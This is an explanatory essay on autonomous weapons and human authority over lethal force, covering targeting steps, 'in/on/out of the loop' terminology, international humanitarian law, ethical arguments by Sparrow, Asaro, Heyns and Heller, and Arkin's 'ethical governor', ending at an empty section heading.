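# Final human authority over lethal force, and the confusion of human-like with human in the language of autonomous weapons

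## What it means for a person to decide on lethal force

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects particular targets and applies force to them without further action by a person. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with an operator watching. Governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These governments have affirmed that human judgement is essential to using the weapons lawfully, but they disagree about what a person must know and do, and when.

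The usual wording makes that disagreement harder to follow. Writers on these weapons often say that a machine "decides" or "judges", and that a person "decided" when the person only approved a machine's output. Whether anyone really decided depends on what happened at each stage of the attack.

### The steps of an attack

The targeting manual of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divides an attack into six steps. Suppose an army has taken over a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front, and its enemy wants to destroy the lorry.

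1. Find. A sensor, such as a camera on an aircraft, picks up a moving object. Analysts work out whether it might be a target, is plainly not one, or needs more watching.
2. Fix. Sensors focus on the object to establish where it is and what it is. The resulting identification can rest on a camera image, on radar or on electronic signals.
3. Track. Sensors follow the lorry. If they lose it, the work of fixing its position starts again.
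4. Target. Staff check that the lorry fits the commander's guidance, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) allow the attack, and that the lorry is on no list of protected objects. They estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Someone with the authority to do so then approves the attack.
5. Engage. The order goes to a crew, and the crew fires. Checks on the target continue during the engagement, since the soldiers may have got out.
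6. Assess. Sensors show whether the weapon hit and what damage it did.

Machines can do much of this. Weapons that finish an attack alone after a person has fired them are old. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Bat, a 1945 glide bomb that steered itself to ships by radar. Some weapons can now carry out the whole sequence. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021).

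The approval in step four is different because someone has to weigh any civilian deaths against the purpose of the attack. Software can compare the lorry's position with a list of hospitals and estimate how many people are within range of the blast. But where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs do not allow anyone to settle the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Phalanx does no such weighing, so it happens only if a person does it before switching the gun to automatic.

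### Autonomous weapons, decision support and "the loop"

The definition of an autonomous weapon above is close to the one in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), though some governments have set a different threshold. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, a radar signal or something similar, and it fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the signature of a type of warship. That person does not choose which object will trigger the weapon and cannot know exactly when or where it will fire. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, while the definition excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target.

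A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the approval to a person. In the attack on the lorry, such a system might flag the lorry in hours of video, place it third on a list and suggest a bomb. The ICRC treats these systems separately from autonomous weapons, which makes legal sense, but the technical difference can be small. The same recognition software could be used in both, and they differ in whether a person has to act between the software's output and the explosion.

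Writers usually classify weapons by the person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle from detection to firing. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, describes three positions.

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Remotely operated armed drones work this way, and Human Rights Watch (2023) lists them among semi-autonomous weapons.
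- With a human on the loop, the weapon can begin an attack and a person can stop it. Phalanx is an example when it runs automatically under an operator's eye.
- With a human out of the loop, a person does neither. The Israeli Harpy patrols a wide area from the air, detects enemy air-defence radars and destroys them. The last human decision is to launch it, and its maker describes it as fully autonomous, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

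These labels are imprecise. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classifies Phalanx as out of the loop, on the ground that no supervisor can keep up with it. It also uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, while the US government uses the term for weapons with a human in the loop. Some systems fit no single label. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes the scholar Brian Cox on one that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator".

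Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop one means. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, takes the case of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance. Either way, a person's position in the loop shows only that they are able to act at some point in the cycle, not what they know or whether they have thought about it.

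### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that apply to every attack. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The lorry is a military objective only while it carries the soldiers. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack says that attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to break one of the other two rules.

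These duties bind people, and the states and armed groups for which they fight. The ICRC argues that a state, being an abstraction, can obey the law only through what human beings do, and points to a treaty rule addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) makes the same point about crime, saying that if someone commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, the weapon was the tool and the crime is still that person's. The ICRC objects for the same reason when proponents of autonomous weapons speak of the weapon making a "decision". In its view, a human being always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

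That seems right as a statement about legal duty, but it oversimplifies what people do in practice, because a person can be legally responsible for an attack despite having had almost no part in deciding on it.

### A four-part test

Final human authority is a more demanding idea than legal responsibility. A person has it over an attack when four things are true:

1. Knowledge. The person knows what is to be attacked and what is around it.
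2. Evaluation. The person weighs whether to attack it, and does not merely check that the equipment is working.
3. Time and power to refuse. The person has long enough to think, and a refusal would actually stop the attack.
4. Answerability. The person answers for the result.

People who otherwise disagree accept much of this. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) asks that a commander or operator be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice changes since the planning, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate and have a quick way to abort. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) similarly requires that anyone who supervises a weapon from on the loop have awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control to do so. Horowitz and Scharre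 add testing and training, which matter because an operator who does not know how the weapon behaves can only guess at what an approval will cause. They also explain why answerability is a concern. If a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, the people who built, bought and launched it may each be able to say, truthfully, that they did not choose that target. A wrongful harm for which no person can fairly bear the responsibility is usually called a responsibility gap.

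How much a person must know is less settled. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on when firing at an aircraft too distant to see. They hold that this pilot has "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 for the human involvement that every attack should have. Sharkey's demand for "full" awareness seems to exclude the pilot. Horowitz and Scharre have the more workable view, since very few modern weapons would pass if the person firing had to see the target. But their example is one of the simpler ones, because the pilot has to tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly or civilian one. Even that can go wrong. During the Iraq war, as Sharkey notes, an American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The same amount of sensor data about a man in a village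 street would leave out most of what matters, such as whether he is armed, is a soldier, or is trying to surrender.

### When the decision falls

A person can meet the four conditions some time before the weapon strikes. A commander who launches a Harpy makes a decision, perhaps with great care, but has nothing more to do after the launch. One of the main disputes in the field is whether this earlier decision is enough.

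According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States holds that people can exercise judgement by planning the mission and setting the weapon's limits. But more than 70 states want human control from a weapon's design through to its use. Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked for awareness and deliberation in "each and every attack". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly describes the International Committee of the Red Cross as holding that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control while the weapon is in use.

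The ICRC nevertheless accepts that the user has to assess whether an autonomous weapon's strikes would be lawful before activating it, because nobody chooses the targets afterwards. It therefore concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

How well a commander can foresee a weapon's effects depends on the target and the place. A commander who sends a weapon against one type of warship, for an hour, over empty sea, can think through nearly everything that might happen, but nobody could do that for an attack on people in a town. The ICRC observes that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and that a soldier raising both hands to surrender may look much the same in sensor data as one raising a rifle. SIPRI (2020),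 the Stockholm peace research institute, writing with the ICRC, says that autonomy never completely removes the human decision, but puts more time and space between that decision and its consequences, and leaves the person with less understanding of what those consequences will be. An early decision can therefore count as a person's decision on lethal force only where little is likely to change between the launch and the strike.

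### Two confusions

In an invented case, a drone films a man standing beside a truck at dusk. Software compares his outline and the long object in his hands with stored examples, and returns a score of 0.91 for the category "armed hostile". The score is above a threshold that somebody set months ago, so a red box appears around the man on an operator's screen, with buttons marked "accept" and "reject". The operator has dozens of these boxes to clear and about ten seconds for each. The operator presses "accept", and a missile kills the man, who was holding a rake. An officer writes in the report that the drone judged the man hostile and the operator decided to strike.

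The word "judged" is an instance of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states or qualities to something that is not human. To judge a man hostile is to form a view of what he intends, but the software only measured how closely one image resembled others. The ICRC warned in 2019 that machines "do not see like humans", and because they do not understand meaning or context, they make mistakes that a person never would. Careful authors use this language too. *Warfare* states that a weapon must "make a reasoned decision" about whether to engage, and gives the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, checking an object's speed and direction. That calculation is useful, but it does not involve the kind of reasoning that proportionality requires. Such shorthand is mostly harmless among engineers who know what the program does, but it does damage when a reader takes it to mean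 that the judgement required by law has already been made.

The word "decided" is wrong for another reason. The operator is a human being and did press the button, but knew only what was in the box, had ten seconds, and was working at a pace that left no room for doubt. The operator could have pressed "reject", but had no basis for doing so. The officer's report names the operator, although somebody else chose the threshold and the pace. This is nominal approval, a sign-off that lacks the knowledge, time or power needed to change the outcome.

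Psychology gives some reason to expect an "accept" in these conditions. Sharkey, from whom the rake comes (Sharkey's example has people loading muckrakes onto a truck and an observer taking them for rifles), explains that people under pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt, invents a story to fit the fragments and ignores whatever is missing. It also favours automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence. Sharkey ranks human control in five levels:

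1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without a person.

The drone operator works at level 3, which Sharkey calls unacceptable even though it has a human in the loop by the usual definition. DiNapoli quotes the technology company IBM as saying that human-in-the-loop approaches "help ensure that an actual person is accountable". In the invented case, the operator can be blamed but had little chance of getting the answer right.

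Sharkey's rejection of the whole level probably goes too far. If the same operator had twenty minutes, a wider picture, a second camera and a commander who expects some refusals, pressing "accept" could record a real decision. The button is the same in both cases, so any assessment has to examine the conditions in which the person presses it.

Either mistake can occur without the other. An officer could describe the software accurately, including its score and threshold, and the operator's ten seconds would still be inadequate. A commander who often talks about what the drone "thinks" might still study the footage for an hour and call off the strike. In practice, though, the first mistake makes the second easier to miss. If a report says the drone has already judged the man, the operator appears to be giving a second opinion, and ten seconds may seem long enough for that. A plainer report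 would state that the software scored the man's image above the threshold and that the operator, with a cropped picture and ten seconds, did not reject the score. Readers could then see that nobody had found out whether the man was an enemy.

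## Arguments for and against reserving the decision to people

Reliability arguments for human authority concern mistakes like the software's failure to recognise the rake in the invented case, and they weaken as machines make fewer mistakes. Arguments of principle would count even against a machine that never made one. If the software had recognised the rake, the man beside the truck would have lived, but nobody would have thought any harder about whether to kill him. Many writers use both kinds of argument, and it is not always obvious which kind a given argument is.

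### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has not malfunctioned. It has "reasons", such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and a human pilot who acted on them would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom a court should try instead:

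1. Fighting a just war requires that some person can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The designers built it to act independently of them. The officer neither chose the target nor could predict the choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
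4. So nobody can fairly bear the responsibility, and it is unethical to send such weapons to war.

This argument depends on a machine that is independent enough that no person is responsible for what it does, yet not enough of a person to be responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects this idea as incoherent, because either the weapon makes real decisions and is answerable for them, or it makes none and people remain responsible. Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 were like the imagined aircraft, and *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) allows that one might equally well regard a robot as a tool with which one person tries to kill another. Even if the machine has no "reasons", an autonomous weapon may still kill people unlawfully in a way that nobody intended or foresaw.

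Some lawyers answer with command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports two versions. Duncan Hollis argues that states and their representatives, who are supposed to answer for war crimes by the forces they command, could answer for robots in the same way. Peter Margulies would hold commanders responsible for what the weapons do. Present law does not quite support this reply, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon has no intent and so commits no crime. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller grants this even though he opposes Sparrow's conclusion. His *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that nearly all scholars think command responsibility does not cover machine subordinates.

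The law can hold people liable for what an autonomous weapon does. Anyone who uses a weapon intending a war crime, or knowing that one is virtually certain, is directly liable, and that person's commander may be liable too. Heller gives the example of a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about the defect, but if the programmer knew, a court could convict the programmer of aiding the crime. After one such failure, anyone involved would find it hard to claim ignorance if it happened again.

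The remaining cases are harms that no one intended or foresaw, and Heller replies that soldiers cause these too. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, has not committed a war crime. Officials are just as forgiving when they describe human errors. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites an American strike in 2015 on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

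Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that this gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Bo argues that the criminal law on attacks mainly covers intended harm, and that a long chain of people lets each person blame another. For example, the commander can say he relied on the intelligence, and the analyst can say he produced the casualty estimate the commander seemed to want. Software makes the chain longer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, a "blank check" for whatever the robots do. That might settle who resigns or who compensates the families, but it is a poor basis for a prison sentence, since the person could have done nothing about the particular death.

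Sparrow presents the responsibility gap as ruling out any use of these weapons, but the argument depends largely on wrongful deaths. A machine that never killed anyone unlawfully would leave no gap. Making the weapons more reliable but still imperfect would make gaps rarer but each one harder to close, because a commander whose weapon had never failed before would have a strong excuse when it did.

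### Whether the law requires someone to deliberate

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose call for deliberation in every attack came up earlier, starts from the law of war itself. The argument of Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, can be put like this:

1. Distinction, proportionality and military necessity (the rule that force must serve a legitimate military purpose) implicitly require human judgement.
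2. An automated process does not exercise human judgement, even if its output matches what a person would have chosen.
3. So nobody may give a machine the authority or the capability to start using lethal force independently of a human judgement that the killing is legitimate.

Asaro places this duty on individuals as well as states, and in peacetime as well as war. Kahn (2022) calls the position "Prohibitionism".

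Heller (2025) disputes the first premise in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The law on whom one may attack depends mostly on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever that soldier intends. Troops surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, an aircrew by waggling the wings, and a warship by lowering its flag. A soldier who privately wishes to give up but shows no sign of it remains a target. Heller calls this the "machine logic" of IHL and adds that soldiers can follow the law only because it works this way. On this view, recognising surrender is a task for sensors and software, and the ICRC's worry that raised hands may resemble a raised rifle is an engineering problem.

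Heller also considers a harder case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might do well if the guns look like toys or if the mother shouts something unambiguous. Heller concedes that a person would be better able to understand the scene if the guns look realistic and the mother says nothing clear. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting sometimes depends on what that civilian intends.

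Asaro has a better case on proportionality. In a passage Heller quotes, Asaro points out that the values of lives and of military objectives are not fixed, and that the act of judging partly sets them. If that is right, there is no independent answer to score a machine against. Investigators cannot check afterwards whether three civilian deaths were "excessive" for one bridge in the way they can check whether a man was a soldier. Heller admits that machines would have trouble applying the test, except with a target so important that only massive civilian harm could be excessive. But Heller replies that soldiers have trouble too, and that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply the test at all.

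Even if that is true, it matters who gives an answer and who has to defend it when nobody can show the answer to be correct. Bo, following the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, similarly objects to asking whether machines "comply better" than people, because the question treats an algorithm's output as if it were a judgement.

Even so, Asaro's argument may not justify a ban. A commander who sends a weapon against warships on an empty sea can judge proportionality before the launch, and nothing in the proportionality rule shows that this judgement must be made seconds before the strike.

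Because the requirement is only implicit, some lawyers look for a stronger legal basis. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, sees legal risks in relying on IHL's general principles and turns to human rights law for a duty of human control. Human Rights Watch relies on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine without compassion or judgement violates the principles of humanity, and that opposition from the public and from governments shows it also violates the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a separate rule or a guide to interpreting other rules, so it probably cannot support a ban on its own.

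### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the argument from dignity to the Human Rights Council in 2013 and developed it in later essays:

1. Every person, enemy soldiers included, has a dignity that forbids others to treat them as an object.
2. To kill someone without treating them as an object, a human being must consider afresh, in that instance, whether to use force.
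3. A machine cannot consider anything. It matches a person to a category.
4. So it is wrong to let a machine determine whether to kill someone, even if it is more accurate than a person.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote Heyns's complaint that the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that reduce people to data points. But Heyns also accepted, in the 2013 report, that if robots could comply with IHL better than people, there could be an obligation to use them.

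Killing people with shells or mines doesn't show them respect either. Heller's examples include bombs dropped from a B-52 at 25,000 feet and drone strikes on groups of unidentified men. They also include two weapons very close to modern autonomous ones: the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within its range, and the Cold War CAPTOR mine, which listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo when it detected one. By 2016, Sparrow was arguing from respect for the enemy's humanity. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to his paper of the same title, raises a similar objection, calling the line between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises critics of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, since the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise it too.

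The objection shows only that other weapons share the fault, and a defender of Heyns could agree and condemn some of them. A gunner who fires at a known artillery battery also differs from a weapon that searches for anyone who fits a profile, because the gunner has decided to attack the people there, even without seeing their faces. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) makes a related point about "reconnaissance by fire", in which troops shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back, but someone who understands what killing is remains in control.

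The torpedo and the mine are harder for Heyns's dignity argument to account for. They select targets by profile and can kill a whole crew, yet few people have called them an affront to dignity. Either using them is wrong too, or a person's earlier decision can be respectful enough when only an enemy submarine is likely to set the weapon off. The second answer seems more plausible, but accepting it means no longer requiring a new human decision for each attack.

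The Holy See reaches Heyns's conclusion from a religious account of the person. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, describes artificial intelligence as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. The note holds that only a human being is a moral agent, and that weapons that strike without direct human intervention therefore lack the capacity for moral judgement, however well they perform. It repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine ever choose to take a human life. Heller could accept the claim about agency and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that a person, not the weapon, has always made the choice.

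### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two further arguments in 2015. One is that deciding rightly whom to kill takes moral judgement, which nobody can reduce to a set of rules. Machines can only follow rules, the argument goes, so no machine can exercise moral judgement. The premise that machines can only follow rules has become harder to defend. As Renic and Schwarz point out while making a different argument, engineers train modern systems and do not merely program them, so a system can pick up distinctions that nobody could have spelled out. Whether training could produce anything as good as moral judgement is an open question, but the impossibility of codifying moral judgement no longer settles it.

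Their other argument applies even if the machine's results are perfect. Suppose a racist joins a just war for the chance to kill people of a hated ethnicity, and then obeys every rule of combat. Something seems wrong with what this soldier does, even though a decent soldier would have caused the same deaths. If so, people who kill in war ought to do it for the right reasons. A machine has no reasons, so its killing is morally defective even when every target is lawful.

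The comparison is not quite fair, because the racist has a bad reason and the machine, like a bullet, has none. Any reasons would presumably belong to the person who sent it. That person may have excellent reasons for attacking an enemy unit but none for killing the particular man the weapon finds, which is probably the best version of the argument. Purves and colleagues write that if autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, that might well override this defect.

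### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz argue from history and not from the nature of machines alone:

1. Systematic killing sorts people into fixed categories, spreads responsibility and makes killing routine.
2. In the past this has devalued the victims and dulled the conscience of the killers, and so weakened restraints on violence.
3. Autonomous weapons kill systematically by their nature, since they work by classification and calculation.
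4. They will therefore tend to weaken restraint as well.

Renic and Schwarz cite the Second Boer War, in which British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The British also uprooted civilians because they might feed the guerrillas, and gave them no chance to show that they were harmless. Some of the worst killing in history was done calmly, and Renic and Schwarz use such episodes to challenge the hope, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin did much to popularise, that robots could be more humane than soldiers because they feel no anger.

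The history supports the second premise better than it supports the conclusion. The planners of the Boer War clearances meant to remove civilians. A weapon that attacks only incoming missiles is just as systematic but has no such purpose. Renic and Schwarz accept that armies have always used systems and that the laws of war are themselves a standardised set of limits.

The arguments for reserving the decision to people are most convincing about the categories used to select targets. A weapon might find every man who fits a profile, without error, and the profile might still be far too broad. Better sensors would make the weapon more thorough in applying the profile without correcting it.

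### The soldier who does not exist

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and does exactly what he or she intends. Heller says decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, least of all in combat.

Heller returns to the example of the children with toy guns and describes the soldier as a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. The fighting all around is hot and loud, and the boys are fifteen. The boys survive only if the recruit reads the mother's expression as fear and not anger, sees that the boys are playing, concludes that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lowers the weapon in time.

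According to research Heller cites, almost 95% of human decisions come from fast, intuitive thinking, which is prone to bias, and the share is probably higher under fire. People also tend to rely on stereotypes when judging the intentions of those unlike themselves. By one estimate, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A bomber crew cannot show mercy to people it never sees, and soldiers who do show mercy may put others at risk. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view and chose to frighten him off rather than shoot him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the trenches were.

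Putting a person in charge of the weapon does not solve the problem, because supervisors have the same failings and some extra ones. They may trust a machine too much or, after bad experiences, too little. They cannot stay alert for hours, and they make mistakes when they suddenly have to become alert. The more reliable the machine is, the less they check it. Heller therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Under this approach, people choose a lawful target or class of targets before the battle, when they have time to think, and establish then that the weapon can deal with it.

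Heller would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the state shows that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would. Once the state has shown this, refusing to use the weapon means accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. Heller thinks the law would then require the state to use it, since armies must take constant care to spare civilians.

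Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller has made the opposite mistake and compared real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of Heller's evidence looks thin. They point out that a figure of nearly 95% for recognising certain weapons comes from a company's promotional video for a product meant to detect concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Another figure, 94.78%, comes from a company whose system sorts photographs of consumer goods. Neither figure shows much about how a system would perform on a smoky street where people are trying to deceive its sensors. Schwarz and Renic also deny that the critics' argument depends on soldiers being saintly. The law of war developed around flawed people, and it assumes they can understand what it means to kill.

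Bo rejects comparing people with machines. Armies mostly use the two together, so a wrong strike may result from a combination of unrepresentative training data, a programmer's assumption and a hurried approval. Bo also doubts that anyone has adequate figures for human targeting errors, which are needed to show that a machine does better.

In the 2025 rejoinder, Heller agrees that states should not take companies' word for what their weapons can do. Heller thinks machines may need decades to match soldiers in dense urban fighting, and may never do so, but expects them to do well sooner in the air and at sea. Heller adds that evidence could prove this prediction wrong, whereas critics who would reject a machine even if it did better than soldiers should admit that they are accepting more deaths.

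Heller is more convincing than the critics about soldiers but less convincing about evidence. The state that has to prove its weapon superior will usually also hold the test results and keep them secret, so the burden of proof is easier to meet than it sounds.

Heller rightly denies that weapons decide anything, but then says that when an autonomous weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill", meaning whoever determined the kinds of target. Someone who wrote a target profile last year knows nothing about the man beside the truck. That person has decided on a category, which falls well short of final human authority over this man's death. Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding in the moment. As with any early decision, that depends on how much can change before the strike. Certification allows time for careful thought, but the people who certify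 a weapon cannot know the circumstances of each later strike.

### What would survive a perfectly accurate machine

Autonomous weapons may also make states more willing to go to war, because their armies would lose fewer soldiers. *Antiqua et Nova* objects that such weapons undermine the principle of war as a last resort. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection and thinks critics understate it, since weapons that spare civilians would make war easier still. But Heller answers that most weapons of the past century had the same effect, and that forcing a state to risk its own soldiers is a questionable way to keep the peace.

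Suppose, then, that engineers built a weapon that never misidentified a target.

| Argument | Against a perfectly accurate machine |
|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Falls away if there are no wrongful deaths |
| Human judgement in distinction | Mostly falls away, since there is usually a right answer |
| Human judgement in proportionality | Holds, since there may be no right answer to get |
| Morality that nobody can codify | Weakens as training replaces written rules |
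| Acting for the right reasons | Holds, but a large saving of lives could outweigh it |
| Dignity, and the Holy See's objection | Holds |
| Systematic killing | Holds against better sensors, though evidence of how armies behave could count against it |
| War becomes easier | Grows stronger |

Reliability arguments justify human control only until an autonomous weapon passes its tests in the conditions where an army means to use it. After that, they give no reason to keep human control, even over weapons that attack people. Heller draws this conclusion and wants people in the loop only while the weapons are untrustworthy. The AI company Anthropic also argued from reliability in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anyone who relies only on this argument should expect to concede more uses of autonomous weapons as the machines improve.

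Arguments of principle rule out more autonomous weapons, but seldom all of them. They allow Phalanx, because shooting down a missile violates no one's dignity. In *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) combine both kinds of argument. They would allow full autonomy in some defensive weapons aimed at objects, but restrict it in lethal weapons and in any that could seriously endanger peace. Purves and colleagues might accept a lethal autonomous weapon that saved enough lives, but the reasoning in *Antiqua et Nova* would rule it out.

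Having a human in the loop is not enough to satisfy the argument from dignity. If a person has a claim to have somebody consider whether to kill him, an operator who approves a target every ten seconds has not met it. On that view, the strike wrongs the person targeted even if he turns out to be holding a rifle.

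## Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" and its guilt variable

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to design the kind of robot described in the reliability arguments, one that follows the law of war better than soldiers do. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, and Arkin set out the full design in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The best-known parts of the design are the "ethical governor", a program that can block the robot's shots, and a variable called guilt, which disables the robot's weapons after unexpected civilian harm. Arkin's team tested both in simulation.

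### The case for a robot that holds its fire

Arkin's argument starts from how soldiers behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Asked about reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers would not say that they would do it. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

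Besides feeling no anger, a robot can hold fire when a target is uncertain, because its destruction matters little. Arkin also hopes that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. He thinks this partly explains why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He does not expect robots to be perfect, and lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the problems still to solve.

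The survey is good evidence about soldiers, and Heller's later challenge to the critics rests on a similar view of them. The survey is weaker evidence for armed robots. Kicking a civilian and covering for a friend are serious wrongs, but a program that vets a drone's shots would not stop them because they are not targeting errors. Arkin suggests that robots serving alongside soldiers could watch for such abuses and report them, but those robots would not need to be armed.

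### How the governor permits or blocks a shot

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, take the name "governor" from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It works like this:

1. Before the mission, people write the rules in a form that a program can check. Some are prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Others are obligations to attack, which come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition applies whenever the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark.
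2. During the mission, the robot's control software proposes an attack. In the simulations it proposed attacking every enemy it identified.
3. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
4. It checks the statements against the rules. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. If none applies, it looks for an obligation, and blocks the attack if it finds none.
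5. A collateral damage estimator searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does the least civilian harm. If even the best option would do more harm than the target's military importance allows, the governor blocks the attack.
6. The robot fires, or the governor reports to the operator which rule stopped it.

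One simulation is based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters in a cemetery, inside an area where it may attack. The control software proposes an attack. The governor has the cemetery listed as a cultural landmark, so it blocks the attack and gives the reason.

Everything after step three depends on the statements being true. Arkin and colleagues assume that software will be able to identify targets accurately, though they acknowledge that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. If the score for the man with the rake had cleared the threshold, the statement "enemy combatant identified" would have entered at step three, and no later step would have checked it.

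### Who signs, and who can overrule the program

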